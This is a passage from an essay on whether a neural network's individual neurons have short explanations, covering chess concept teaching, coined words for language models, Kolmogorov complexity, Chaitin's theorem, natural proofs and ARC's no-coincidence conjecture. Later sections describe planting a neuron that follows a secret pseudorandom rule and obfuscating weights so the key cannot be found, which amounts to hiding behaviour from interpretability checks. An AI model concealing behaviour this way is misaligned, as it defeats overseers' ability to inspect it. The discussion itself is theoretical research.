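Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain is probably still more than luck, but it is less certain than reported.

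It's also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to such an effect. Another group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have settled this. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

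If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned something that is very hard to put into words. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue the attack on Black's king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers' rough label for the concept is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any label oversimplifies it. The label would score badly as an explanation because it also fits many positions in which AlphaZero would do something else. The grandmasters seem to have learned more from a few worked examples than they could have from the label.

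The researchers had selected the concepts, which were directions, for teachability, so the result of eight out of 13 can't tell us how many of AlphaZero's neurons people could learn to predict. The readers were also grandmasters in the top 0.004% of ranked players, and a beginner who saw the same four examples would probably learn nothing from them. A claim that a concept is learnable therefore has to specify who can learn it and from how many examples.

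### New words that models can read

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim coined words for a language model to read. A model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers until prompts containing the word produced the kind of response they wanted.

One of their new words stood for variety. When they asked the language model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made the guesses much more varied. They also trained a word on responses that Gemma had rated highly. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma's ratings of them averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. By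 reading the responses, the researchers could learn what Gemma rates highly, which included effusive language.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared such words with ordinary English. They trained new words for seven kinds of response, such as flattering, very short or deliberately wrong ones. They then asked the model what each word meant, had a second model summarise its answers, and put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. For each version, they measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual responses and the training examples:

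| What the prompt contained | Share of the gap closed, average of seven concepts |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description in English | 83% |
| The best of the single English words that the model gave as synonyms | 39% |

On average, a long description worked nearly as well as the new word, which supports the concession that existing words are enough if there is no limit on length. But for a word that made the model use "like" very often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the new word closed all of it.

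These seven concepts were easy to put into English because the researchers had used English instructions to produce the examples. They also tried a harder concept, responses that a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it assigns a reference response. Such responses appeared 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word.

Some of Gemma's synonyms make no sense to people. It had learned a new word that made it answer in a single sentence, and one synonym it gave for that word was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers dropped from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini had not learned the new word, but "lack" also cut its median response from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity.

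This matters for neurons because the simulator that Bills and colleagues used is also a language model. Imagine a neuron that fires on short replies, with the explanation "lack". A simulator that takes "lack" to mean brevity would predict the activations well, so the explanation would score highly, but a human reader would get nearly every prediction wrong. The same text would therefore explain the neuron to the simulator but not to the human.

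New words coined by people can be just as hard for machines to process. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation performance on average.

### Many explanations of one small network

Coined words show that a standard can be so permissive that everything passes. The same happens with accounts of how a network computes its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a network small enough to check every candidate account. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, the odd-number rule for two inputs. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

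There is more than one way to compute this. A network could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and require both conditions. Or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second", and accept either. The outputs are the same, but the intermediate results differ:

| Inputs | At least one? | Not both? | Only the first? | Only the second? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
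| 0, 0 | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | no | no | no | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the network uses either method. They looked for neurons whose activations could stand for the intermediate results, then changed these activations and checked whether the output changed as it should under that method. Both methods passed, and across the two the researchers found 159 ways to match intermediate results to neurons, all with perfect scores. When they started from the network instead, they found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and 25 ways of reading such sub-networks as logic gates that fit the activations exactly.

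The two methods predict firing on exactly the same inputs, so a researcher who wants to know when the output is 1 can use either. They conflict only for someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could either accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, or adopt stricter criteria.

If such an explanation is easy to find, we learn little about the network from its existence. But if no explanation passed even a permissive test, that would be a strong result.

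In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a test in which a researcher uses a mapping to match the steps of an algorithm to a network's activations. They prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that if the mapping can be any function, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm.

For example, suppose a neuron in the XOR network outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on the four possible inputs. Because the numbers are all different, the neuron only identifies the input, and a lookup table can do the computing by translating the numbers into whatever intermediate results an algorithm needs. With one table, the neuron stands for "at least one bit is 1", and with another it stands for "only the first bit is 1".

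Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which use weighted sums of activations. They assume that networks encode features linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that without such an assumption, there is no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its fit.

In explanations of neurons, the predictor has the role of the mapping, and a powerful enough predictor can likewise make a trivial explanation succeed. A predictor that could run GPT-2 XL would need only the text "neuron 3,107 in layer 10" to predict every activation perfectly. The length budget limits only the text, so the standard also has to specify what information and computation the predictor may use.

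### Explained but not understood

Philosophers disagree about whether a system too complicated for people to follow has an explanation. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a kind of knower if that knower's nature makes it impossible to know all the steps relevant to knowing the result. He was writing about computer simulations, but the definition also fits neural networks. Reading out GPT-2 XL's weights would take one person 47 years. A thousand people could share the task and finish in 17 days, but none of them would know all the steps.

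Opacity in this sense differs from lacking a short explanation. Nobody can follow every step by which a large network recognises a pet, but if one of its neurons fires on pets and nothing else, "pets" predicts perfectly when it fires. Conversely, a person can check every weight of the hand-built odd-number neuron in a few minutes, but no formula that names each feature only once explains it.

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2021) that neural networks are explainable in the same ways as anything else in science. For example, one can derive an output from the weights and the input, just as one can derive an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the planets. A more complex network has a longer derivation, which may be harder to understand but is still an explanation. On their account, interpreting a network means turning an explanation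 of it into one that people understand better.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and argues that some decisions of very advanced systems will be unexplainable. His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. Listing all hundred with their weights isn't useful, and mentioning only the top two is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. He writes that reporting everything exactly amounts to copying the model.

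More generally, he compares explanation with lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing information. No method can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones. Some decisions must therefore be impossible to shorten too. But this counting argument shows only that some possible cases are incompressible, not that a trained network is one of them. The verdict also depends on the demand for complete accuracy. If two of the hundred facts predicted 97% of the loan decisions, most people would say they explain a good deal.

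Yampolskiy also expects some concepts to be too difficult for every human. He puts the barrier at an IQ of 250 or lower, since nobody has ever scored higher, but he doesn't identify a concept that requires such a score. In the chess study, grandmasters apparently learned some concepts from AlphaZero, so a program's superhuman skill alone doesn't put all of its concepts beyond human understanding. However, they failed to find AlphaZero's answer in more than half of the final puzzles. That might reflect a limit of human ability, but they might equally have failed because they had only four examples per concept.

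### Facts and words

Three imaginary neurons show how much of this is a disagreement about words:

| Neuron | Can one person follow every step? | Can its activation be derived from the weights? | Does a short text predict it perfectly? | Does a short text score at least 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built neuron that fires on odd numbers of features | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neuron in a huge network that fires on pets, with a few irregular exceptions | no | yes | no | yes |
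| Neuron in a huge network with no short rule | no | yes | no | no |

Humphreys, Erasmus and his co-authors, and Yampolskiy could all accept every entry in this table and still disagree about which neurons have an explanation. Humphreys asks whether a person can follow every step. For Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, a derivation is enough, so all three neurons have an explanation. Yampolskiy requires a comprehensible text that is perfectly accurate, and only the odd-number neuron has one. Many interpretability researchers would accept a score of 0.95 and say that only the last neuron lacks an explanation. No experiment could show which of these uses of "explanation" is correct.

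The choice of threshold depends on what the explanation is for, so it is neither a fact about the neuron nor only a matter of words. A few exceptions are acceptable in a rough overview of a network, but not when someone relies on a neuron to detect rare, dangerous requests and the exceptions are those requests.

Other disagreements are about facts, which can't be worked out from the philosophers' definitions. Researchers can investigate how many trained neurons are like the last one in the table, whether a particular text reaches a score of 0.95, and whether people can learn to predict a neuron after seeing twenty examples. Whether some concepts are beyond every human is also a factual question, but nobody knows how to test it conclusively.

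A claim that a neuron is unexplainable should therefore specify both the language and the readers. One such claim is that no English text of up to 50 words enables an adult with an hour of training to predict the neuron's activity with a score of 0.8. If the training may include new words, the claim must also cover every word the adult could learn in that hour. Experiments can provide evidence for such a claim, but nobody can prove it, because nobody has a precise theory of what people can learn.

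If the explanations are computer programs, the verdict doesn't depend on the reader, because a program makes the same predictions whoever runs it. The choice of programming language still matters, but a theorem limits how much it can change the length of the shortest program.

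## Can a neuron be proved to have no short explanation at all?

Most conceivable neurons have no explanation that fits in sixty tokens. There are too many texts of that length for anyone to test, but counting them is enough to prove the claim, whatever the texts mean and whoever reads them. Proving that one particular neuron has no such explanation is much harder.

### More behaviours than texts

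Suppose a test has ten inputs, the language has 50 texts, and an explanation may be wrong about at most one input. A neuron can fire or stay silent on each input, so it can behave in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Each text matches one of these behaviours exactly and differs from ten others on one input. The 50 texts can therefore explain at most 50 × 11 = 550 behaviours, leaving at least 474 unexplained.

The same count works for the 10³⁰⁰ possible texts of sixty tokens, or about 2⁹⁹⁷. On 10,000 inputs, a neuron can behave in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. If an explanation may be wrong about 10% of the inputs, each text explains every behaviour that differs from its predictions in at most 1,000 places. The number of such behaviours is at most 2 to the power of 10,000 × H(0.1), where

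H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

and H(0.1) is 0.469. One text therefore explains at most 2⁴⁶⁹⁰ behaviours, and all the texts together explain at most 2⁹⁹⁷ × 2⁴⁶⁹⁰ = 2⁵⁶⁸⁷. That is a share of 2⁻⁴³¹³ of all behaviours.

Any fixed predictor gives the same result, because it turns each text into only one set of predictions. Even if explanations are allowed errors on 31% of the inputs, at most one behaviour in 2⁷¹ has one. With 10% errors allowed, the count needs at least about 1,900 inputs to prove anything. With only 1,000, the upper limit on how many behaviours the texts could explain is higher than the total number of behaviours.

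The count also fails for neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires on 1% of the 10,000 inputs has only about 2⁸⁰⁸ possible behaviours. There are more texts than that, so the count can't rule out that each behaviour has its own perfect explanation. The text "never fires" is also 99% accurate for all of them. A stricter score and a larger test solve this. On a million inputs, there are about 2⁸⁰⁸⁰⁰ ways to fire on exactly 1%, and each text can reach an IoU of 0.5 for at most about 2⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰ of them, so all the texts together explain fewer than one in 2³³⁰⁰⁰.

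A more serious limit is that training doesn't pick a neuron's behaviour at random, so explainable behaviours may be rare among all conceivable ones but common among trained neurons. The same limit applies to Yampolskiy's argument about compression.

The count does apply to a neuron built by tossing a coin for each of the 10,000 inputs, so the builder can be practically certain that it has no explanation of this kind. But someone who receives the finished neuron can't tell from its behaviour whether the builder tossed coins or followed a rule.

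### The length of the shortest program

One could try to prove that no such rule exists, at least among computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, defines it using a decompressor U, an algorithm that turns descriptions into strings:

C(x) = the smallest |y| for which U(y) = x

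Here |y| is the length of the description y in bits. The string that repeats "01" a million times has two million bits, but a program of a few dozen characters can print it, so its complexity is low. For a string of coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it.

A neuron's behaviour on 10,000 inputs can also be written as a string, called its record, with a 1 for each input on which it fires and a 0 for each of the others. An explanation refers to the inputs, so the program that prints the record should be allowed to read them. Shen calls the length of the shortest such program the record's conditional complexity. If this length is more than 1,000 bits, no program of 1,000 bits or fewer predicts the neuron perfectly. Ruling out imperfect explanations too requires showing that no program of 1,000 bits or fewer prints a string close to the record.

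Complexity depends on the decompressor, and so on the programming language. Shen explains why the dependence is limited by comparing it to a self-extracting archive. Someone who sends a compressed file to a friend without the right software can include the software in the file. In the same way, if v is a program that carries out another decompressor V, then U can use any description written for V once v is placed in front of it:

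C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v|

The extra length |v| is the same for every string. Switching between two general-purpose languages therefore changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, a result called the invariance theorem.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, says that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. That is true if the shortest program has billions of bits, but not if the length budget is 1,000 bits. Chaitin (1995), in *The Limits of Mathematics*, designed a version of the programming language LISP in which he could measure such constants. He showed that a string of n bits has complexity at most 2n + 1,106 in this language. The 1,106 bits are the length of a simple program that reads and prints a string, so that program alone exceeds the 1,000-bit budget.

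For English, the constant is enormous because v must be able to read English. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. Suppose someone proved that no program shorter than a million bits produces a neuron's record on ten million inputs. A text of sixty tokens might still explain the neuron to that language model, because a program containing both the text and the model would be far longer than a million bits.

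The constant can also make a neuron look simpler than it is. A language designer can give any single record a one-bit program, just as the word "blick" gave any neuron a three-word explanation. Anyone making a claim about 1,000-bit programs therefore has to name a programming language that wasn't designed around the neuron.

### Theorems about whole systems

Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove limits on explaining AI models. He treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g. According to his "complexity gap theorem", if g is less complex than f by more than a constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for g would also be a program for f, so f could not be more complex than g.

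The theorem guarantees only that any short explanation differs from the neuron on at least one input. Suppose a neuron fires on pets, with one irregular exception in every billion photographs. The explanation "fires on pets" is wrong on those exceptions, as the theorem requires, but it would still pass any threshold researchers are likely to set.

Another of Rao's theorems allows explanations to contain errors. He considers a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2ⁿ inputs, and claims that almost certainly every explanation up to nearly 2ⁿ bits long is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong. With n = 20, there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a program of about 786,000 bits can list the outputs for three quarters of them and predict the more common value for the rest. It is then wrong about at most an eighth of the inputs.

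Rao's proof works by counting explanations, much like the count of texts above. It holds only for lengths up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, or 189,000 bits in this example. With that correction, the theorem still rules out a huge range of explanations, but only for functions chosen at random.

Rao also studies functions whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. You can approximate such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small cubes and listing one output per cube. With two cubes along each side, a function of ten numbers needs a list of 1,024 outputs, and a function of 768 numbers needs 2⁷⁶⁸. But a function may have a much shorter explanation than this list. Rao gives a minimum error for short explanations of every such function, which can't be right as stated, because a function that always outputs zero meets his conditions and "always zero" explains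 it perfectly.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things can't all hold at once: a complex task, a system that performs it well, an explanation that determines the system's behaviour completely, and an explanation short enough for people to understand. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, their inequality is

length of the explanation − log₂ Q(y | x) ≥ C(y | x)

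where Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives to the correct output y for the input x, and lengths are in bits. The inequality holds because one can use a complete explanation to compress y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the system's probabilities, and can then identify an output with probability 2⁻ᵇ using about b more bits. The explanation and these extra bits together are a description of y, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description.

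Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the system gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. A complete explanation then needs roughly 8,000 bits. A worse system could have a shorter explanation, because it would give the correct output a lower probability.

Suzuki and Wang point out that their result also covers a system's internal states if those states count as part of the output. For a single neuron, the output could be its record on all the test inputs. A complete explanation gives that record a probability of 1, so the logarithm is zero. The inequality then requires the explanation to be at least about as long as the record's shortest description, which is true by definition and doesn't help determine whether that description is long.

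A complex system can also consist of simple neurons. If each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had an explanation of 1,000 bits, the explanations would total about 307 million bits. A proof that the whole network needs at least 100 million bits would therefore not rule out a short explanation for every neuron.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. They conclude that researchers should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Most explanations of neurons are already meant to score well, not perfectly, so the theorem doesn't rule them out.

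### Why proofs about one neuron run out

To prove that a particular neuron has no short program, one has to prove a statement of the form C(x) > n, where x is the neuron's record. In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that every sound system of axioms can prove such statements only up to a certain n.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that are precise enough for a computer to list all the theorems one after another. Mathematicians can carry out almost all of their proofs in one such system, the set theory ZFC. A formal system is sound if all its theorems are true. Chaitin's argument goes as follows:

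1. Write a program that lists the theorems of the system until it finds one of the form C(x) > n, for any string x. The program then prints that x and stops.
2. The program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed part of p bits. Its total length is about p + log₂ n.
3. If the program finds such a theorem, it prints x. The complexity of x is then at most p + log₂ n.
4. But according to the theorem, the complexity of x is greater than n. If n is greater than p + log₂ n, the theorem is false, which is impossible in a sound system. So the system has no such theorem.

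Suppose p is 5,000 and n is 10,000. The number 10,000 takes 14 bits, so the program has 5,014 bits. If the system could prove that some string has no program of 10,000 bits or fewer, this program would find the proof and print the string.

Such strings are common. Shen gives the example of tossing a coin a million times and writing down the results. The complexity of this string is almost certainly greater than 100,000. Ordinary set theory can prove by a simple count that most strings of this length are that complex, but it can't prove this about any particular string.

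*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that an algorithm can calculate such a limit from the axioms, but no algorithm can name, for every consistent system of this kind, a string whose complexity is above the limit. So one can't get around the theorem by generating strings certified to be complex.

Allowing errors doesn't make such a proof possible either. If no program of up to n bits prints the record with at most 1,000 errors, then no such program prints it exactly. A proof of the first statement would therefore also prove the second, and Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof of the second for large n.

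### Does the limit apply at 1,000 bits?

A sixty-token text carries about 1,000 bits, so it matters whether Chaitin's limit is above or below that. Shen roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of axioms and programming language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses 5,000 bits as an illustration for ZFC. In Chaitin's version of LISP, a formal system whose own complexity is N bits can't prove that any particular object has complexity above N + 4,696 bits. These figures are all well above 1,000, but they are upper estimates, so the true limit may be lower.

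Another way to estimate the limit is to look for short programs whose behaviour the axioms can't settle. Researchers usually do this with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape and have a number of internal states. For a machine with n states and two symbols, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next in each of 2n situations. Written out directly, the table takes about 2n × (2 + log₂(n + 1)) bits.

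*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine with 7,910 states that runs forever, though ZFC can't prove that it does if certain stronger axioms are consistent. By October 2026, others had reduced the number of states to 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The 215-state machine searches through all possible proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency.

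The 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits to describe. Chaitin's program would be similar, but it would search for a theorem of the form C(x) > n, rather than a contradiction, and then print x. It would probably need more bits, so the best construction of this kind may put the limit at several thousand bits. Nobody has shown that Chaitin's theorem applies at 1,000 bits.

| Program | Approximate length in bits | What is known |
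|---|---|---|
| Any Turing machine with 5 states | 46 | Researchers have settled which ones stop |
| Some Turing machines with 6 states | 58 | Settling them appears to require solving hard open problems |
| A 15-state machine for a conjecture by Erdős | 180 | Stops only if the conjecture is false |
| A 25-state machine for Goldbach's conjecture | 335 | Stops only if the conjecture is false |
| The 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction | 4,200 | ZF can't prove that it runs forever, if ZF is consistent |

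The results for 5, 6, 15 and 25 states come from *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The 25-state machine checks these even numbers one by one and stops if it finds one that isn't.

Some short programs can prevent a proof even at lengths where Chaitin's theorem doesn't. For example, a program could search for the first counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and then print the first 10,000 binary digits after the point in that number's square root. To show that this program doesn't print a certain neuron's record, one would have to prove the conjecture, or prove that the first counterexample's square root doesn't have those digits. The program probably needs fewer than 1,000 bits in a reasonable language, and there are many more like it. A proof that no program of 1,000 bits or fewer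 prints the neuron's record has to rule out all of them.

Such programs can be very short. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* mentions a 74-bit program in another simple programming language that is a "cryptid", meaning that its behaviour appears to depend on a hard open problem. Scott Aaronson once conjectured that there is a machine with 20 states or fewer that ZF fails to settle, which would take at most 256 bits. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), he suggests that 7, 8 or 9 states might be enough, which would take at most about 96 bits.

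The limit also depends on the programming language. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports an objection by Panu Raatikainen, who showed that the limit can be made as high as one likes by choosing a suitable language. If every useful program in a language must begin with a million zeros, it is easy to prove that a neuron has no program of 1,000 bits, but this is true even of a neuron that fires on full stops. A proof is interesting only if the language gives short programs to things that people find simple.

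### Explanations with a time limit

Chaitin's theorem is about programs that may run for any length of time. People can only use an explanation if they can compute its predictions in a reasonable time, so it makes sense to limit the running time as well as the length.

With a time limit, a computer can determine whether any program up to the maximum length reproduces the neuron's record. It runs each program, stops it when its time is up, and compares what it has printed with the record. Shen uses the same idea to show how a computer can approach the true complexity from above. Allowing more time may reveal a shorter program, but it never rules out one already found.

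Sixty-token texts with a fixed predictor already have a time limit, because the predictor always finishes. Chaitin's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a proof that no such text explains a particular neuron. If the claim is true, a complete list of the texts and their scores proves it. But the list has 10³⁰⁰ entries, and a computer scoring 10¹⁸ texts per second would need about 10²⁶⁴ times the age of the universe to produce it.

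A much shorter proof might exist. The search is an NP problem, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. If P = NP, every such problem has a reasonably fast method that either finds a solution or shows that none exists. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, so they don't expect a fast method that works for every neuron. There could still be a good method for many neurons, such as a test that shows from a neuron's record that no short rule could have produced that record.

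### Short rules that look like chance

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any test could show that a neuron has no short explanation. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions. These functions follow a short rule, but nobody who sees only their inputs and outputs can efficiently tell them from functions chosen at random.

The construction starts with a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Suppose it turns 128 bits into 256. The function's secret key is 128 random bits. To calculate the output for an input such as 011, we apply the generator to the key and split the result into two 128-bit halves. The first digit is 0, so we keep the left half. We then apply the generator to that half and keep the right half of the result, because the second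 digit is 1. The third digit is also 1, so we repeat that step. The output is the first bit of the last half we kept.

For inputs of 20 digits, this takes 20 steps per input and covers about a million inputs. The complete rule is the 128-bit key and a short program for the generator. If the generator is secure, telling the function from a random one should be infeasible. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

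Someone could plant a neuron that fires when such a function outputs 1. A short program would completely explain the neuron, and anyone with the key could predict each activation in a fraction of a second. But without the key, no efficient method that looks only at inputs and activations could predict it noticeably better than guessing. Its activations would pass every efficient test of randomness, just like those of the neuron built with coin tosses.

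Every search that uses only inputs and activations would fail on the planted neuron for the same reason, so running a thousand of them wouldn't help. Adding more inputs wouldn't help either, unless the search had enough computing power to break the generator.

### Natural proofs

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to prove that certain functions need large circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, and the circuit complexity of a function is the smallest number of gates that can compute it. A fast program has an equivalent circuit that isn't much larger than the number of steps the program takes. So if a neuron's behaviour has high circuit complexity, no fast program, short or long, can explain it.

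Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied a common strategy for such proofs in work they first presented in 1994. The strategy is to find a property that complicated functions have and simple ones lack. They called a proof natural if the property meets these conditions:

- Given the complete table of a function's inputs and outputs, a computer can check efficiently whether the function has the property.
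- A sizeable share of all functions have it.
- No function with a small circuit has it.

Razborov and Rudich proved that if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no property meets all three conditions. Suppose one did, and half of all functions had it. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, so none of them would have the property. Checking for it would then be an efficient way to distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, since half of the random functions would have it. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish the two.

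The argument also works when the share is much smaller than half. For a table with a million entries, a share of one in a million functions would be enough, because a difference that small would break a strong pseudorandom function.

"Efficiently" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. The test may therefore read the whole table, which for inputs of 20 digits has about 2²⁰ entries. A test whose running time is the cube of that takes 2⁶⁰ steps. Trying all the keys of a 128-bit pseudorandom function takes up to 2¹²⁸ steps, and for a good function nobody knows a much faster method. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the length of the input, so it doesn't give exact numbers for tables of a particular size.

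For neurons, the theorem means that probably no efficient test can work from a complete record, certify a sizeable share of random behaviours as having no fast explanation, and never make a mistake. The count proves that nearly all random behaviours lack a short explanation, but a test that certified them would also have to certify some planted neurons that do have one.

But the theorem doesn't rule out every proof. Certificates in restricted languages, such as logical formulas of three concepts, are possible because those languages are too weak to express pseudorandom functions. A proof may also use a property that hardly any function has. For example, the argument that an odd-number neuron has no explanation with fewer than ten features is specific to that rule. And a test that is allowed to run long enough can try every explanation.

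### What the weights add

Pseudorandom functions are secure only against someone who doesn't know the key. If a network computes one, its weights have to contain the key in some form, and researchers can read the weights. If the builder stored the key openly, someone who examined the weights might recognise the construction and find the explanation that no search of inputs and activations could. The natural-proofs theorem doesn't cover tests that read the weights either, because it applies only to tests that use the table alone.

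We can also use the weights to prove things about untested inputs. For the hand-built odd-number neuron, we can prove from the weights of its eleven-neuron network that it follows the rule on all 1,024 combinations of features. The argument about missing features then rules out every explanation that ignores any feature. With 100 features, nobody could run the network on all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the same proof would still fit on a page.

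However, the weights give only an upper limit on a neuron's complexity. As Rao notes, one can describe a network by listing its weights and architecture, so its complexity can't be much greater than the length of that list. For GPT-2 XL at 16 bits per weight, the list is about 24 billion bits long. A lower limit requires showing that no shorter description works, and the weights don't show that directly. Chaitin's theorem still applies to programs without a time limit, because its proof assumes nothing about where the string comes from or what else people know about it.

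Even if a neuron has a short explanation, the weights may not reveal it. Under certain assumptions, cryptographers can rewrite a program so that it still works but its secrets are extremely hard to extract. A network built from such a program could contain a key that nobody can find by reading the weights. Training isn't designed to hide anything, though. The no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether a network's structure must always contain a reason for behaviour that would be very unlikely by chance.

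## Should trained neurons be expected to have explanations?

Nobody knows how to prove that a particular neuron in a language model has no explanation in English, so judging whether it has one depends partly on how probable an explanation seemed before anyone searched. Some researchers think an explanation is very probable, because training makes a network behave in ways that would almost never arise by chance, and they expect any such behaviour to have a reason. Others expect most of what a large network does to be too irregular for a short description.

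### Coincidences and reasons

Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but most mathematicians believe it. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggests they believe it because they see no reason for one digit to be more common than the others, and without a reason, an imbalance would be an outrageous coincidence. His no-coincidence principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

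The reason need not be a proof. For example, 13 of the prime numbers up to 100 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and only 11 leave a remainder of 1. The first group usually stays ahead as the count continues. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, applies the principle to neural networks. GPT-4 predicts text far better than a network with random weights. If Gowers is right, something in GPT-4's structure accounts for the difference.

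### A conjecture about circuits

Such an informal principle is hard to argue about, so ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a mathematical statement about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length, and the input can always be recovered from the output. ARC considers circuits with 3n bits in which no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

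A random circuit almost certainly lacks this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The probability that none does is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

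Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones, and anyone who looks at it can see why it has the property. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that a computer can check:

> There is a fast program, the checker, that takes a reversible circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

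"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. For example, the advice might be that every bit passes through a gate that flips it, and the checker would confirm this.

The checker may make mistakes. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter, so the circuit has the property with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ), or about 0.37. Circuits like this have the property by chance, and the advice can't point to anything beyond the unchanged bits. Since the checker has to accept them on that basis, it will also accept similar circuits that lack the property. The conjecture allows these mistakes because very few random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

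ARC notes that if the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, roughly, that whenever a search has no solution, there is a reasonably short proof of that. Most computer scientists doubt this, so the conjecture has to allow the checker to make some mistakes.

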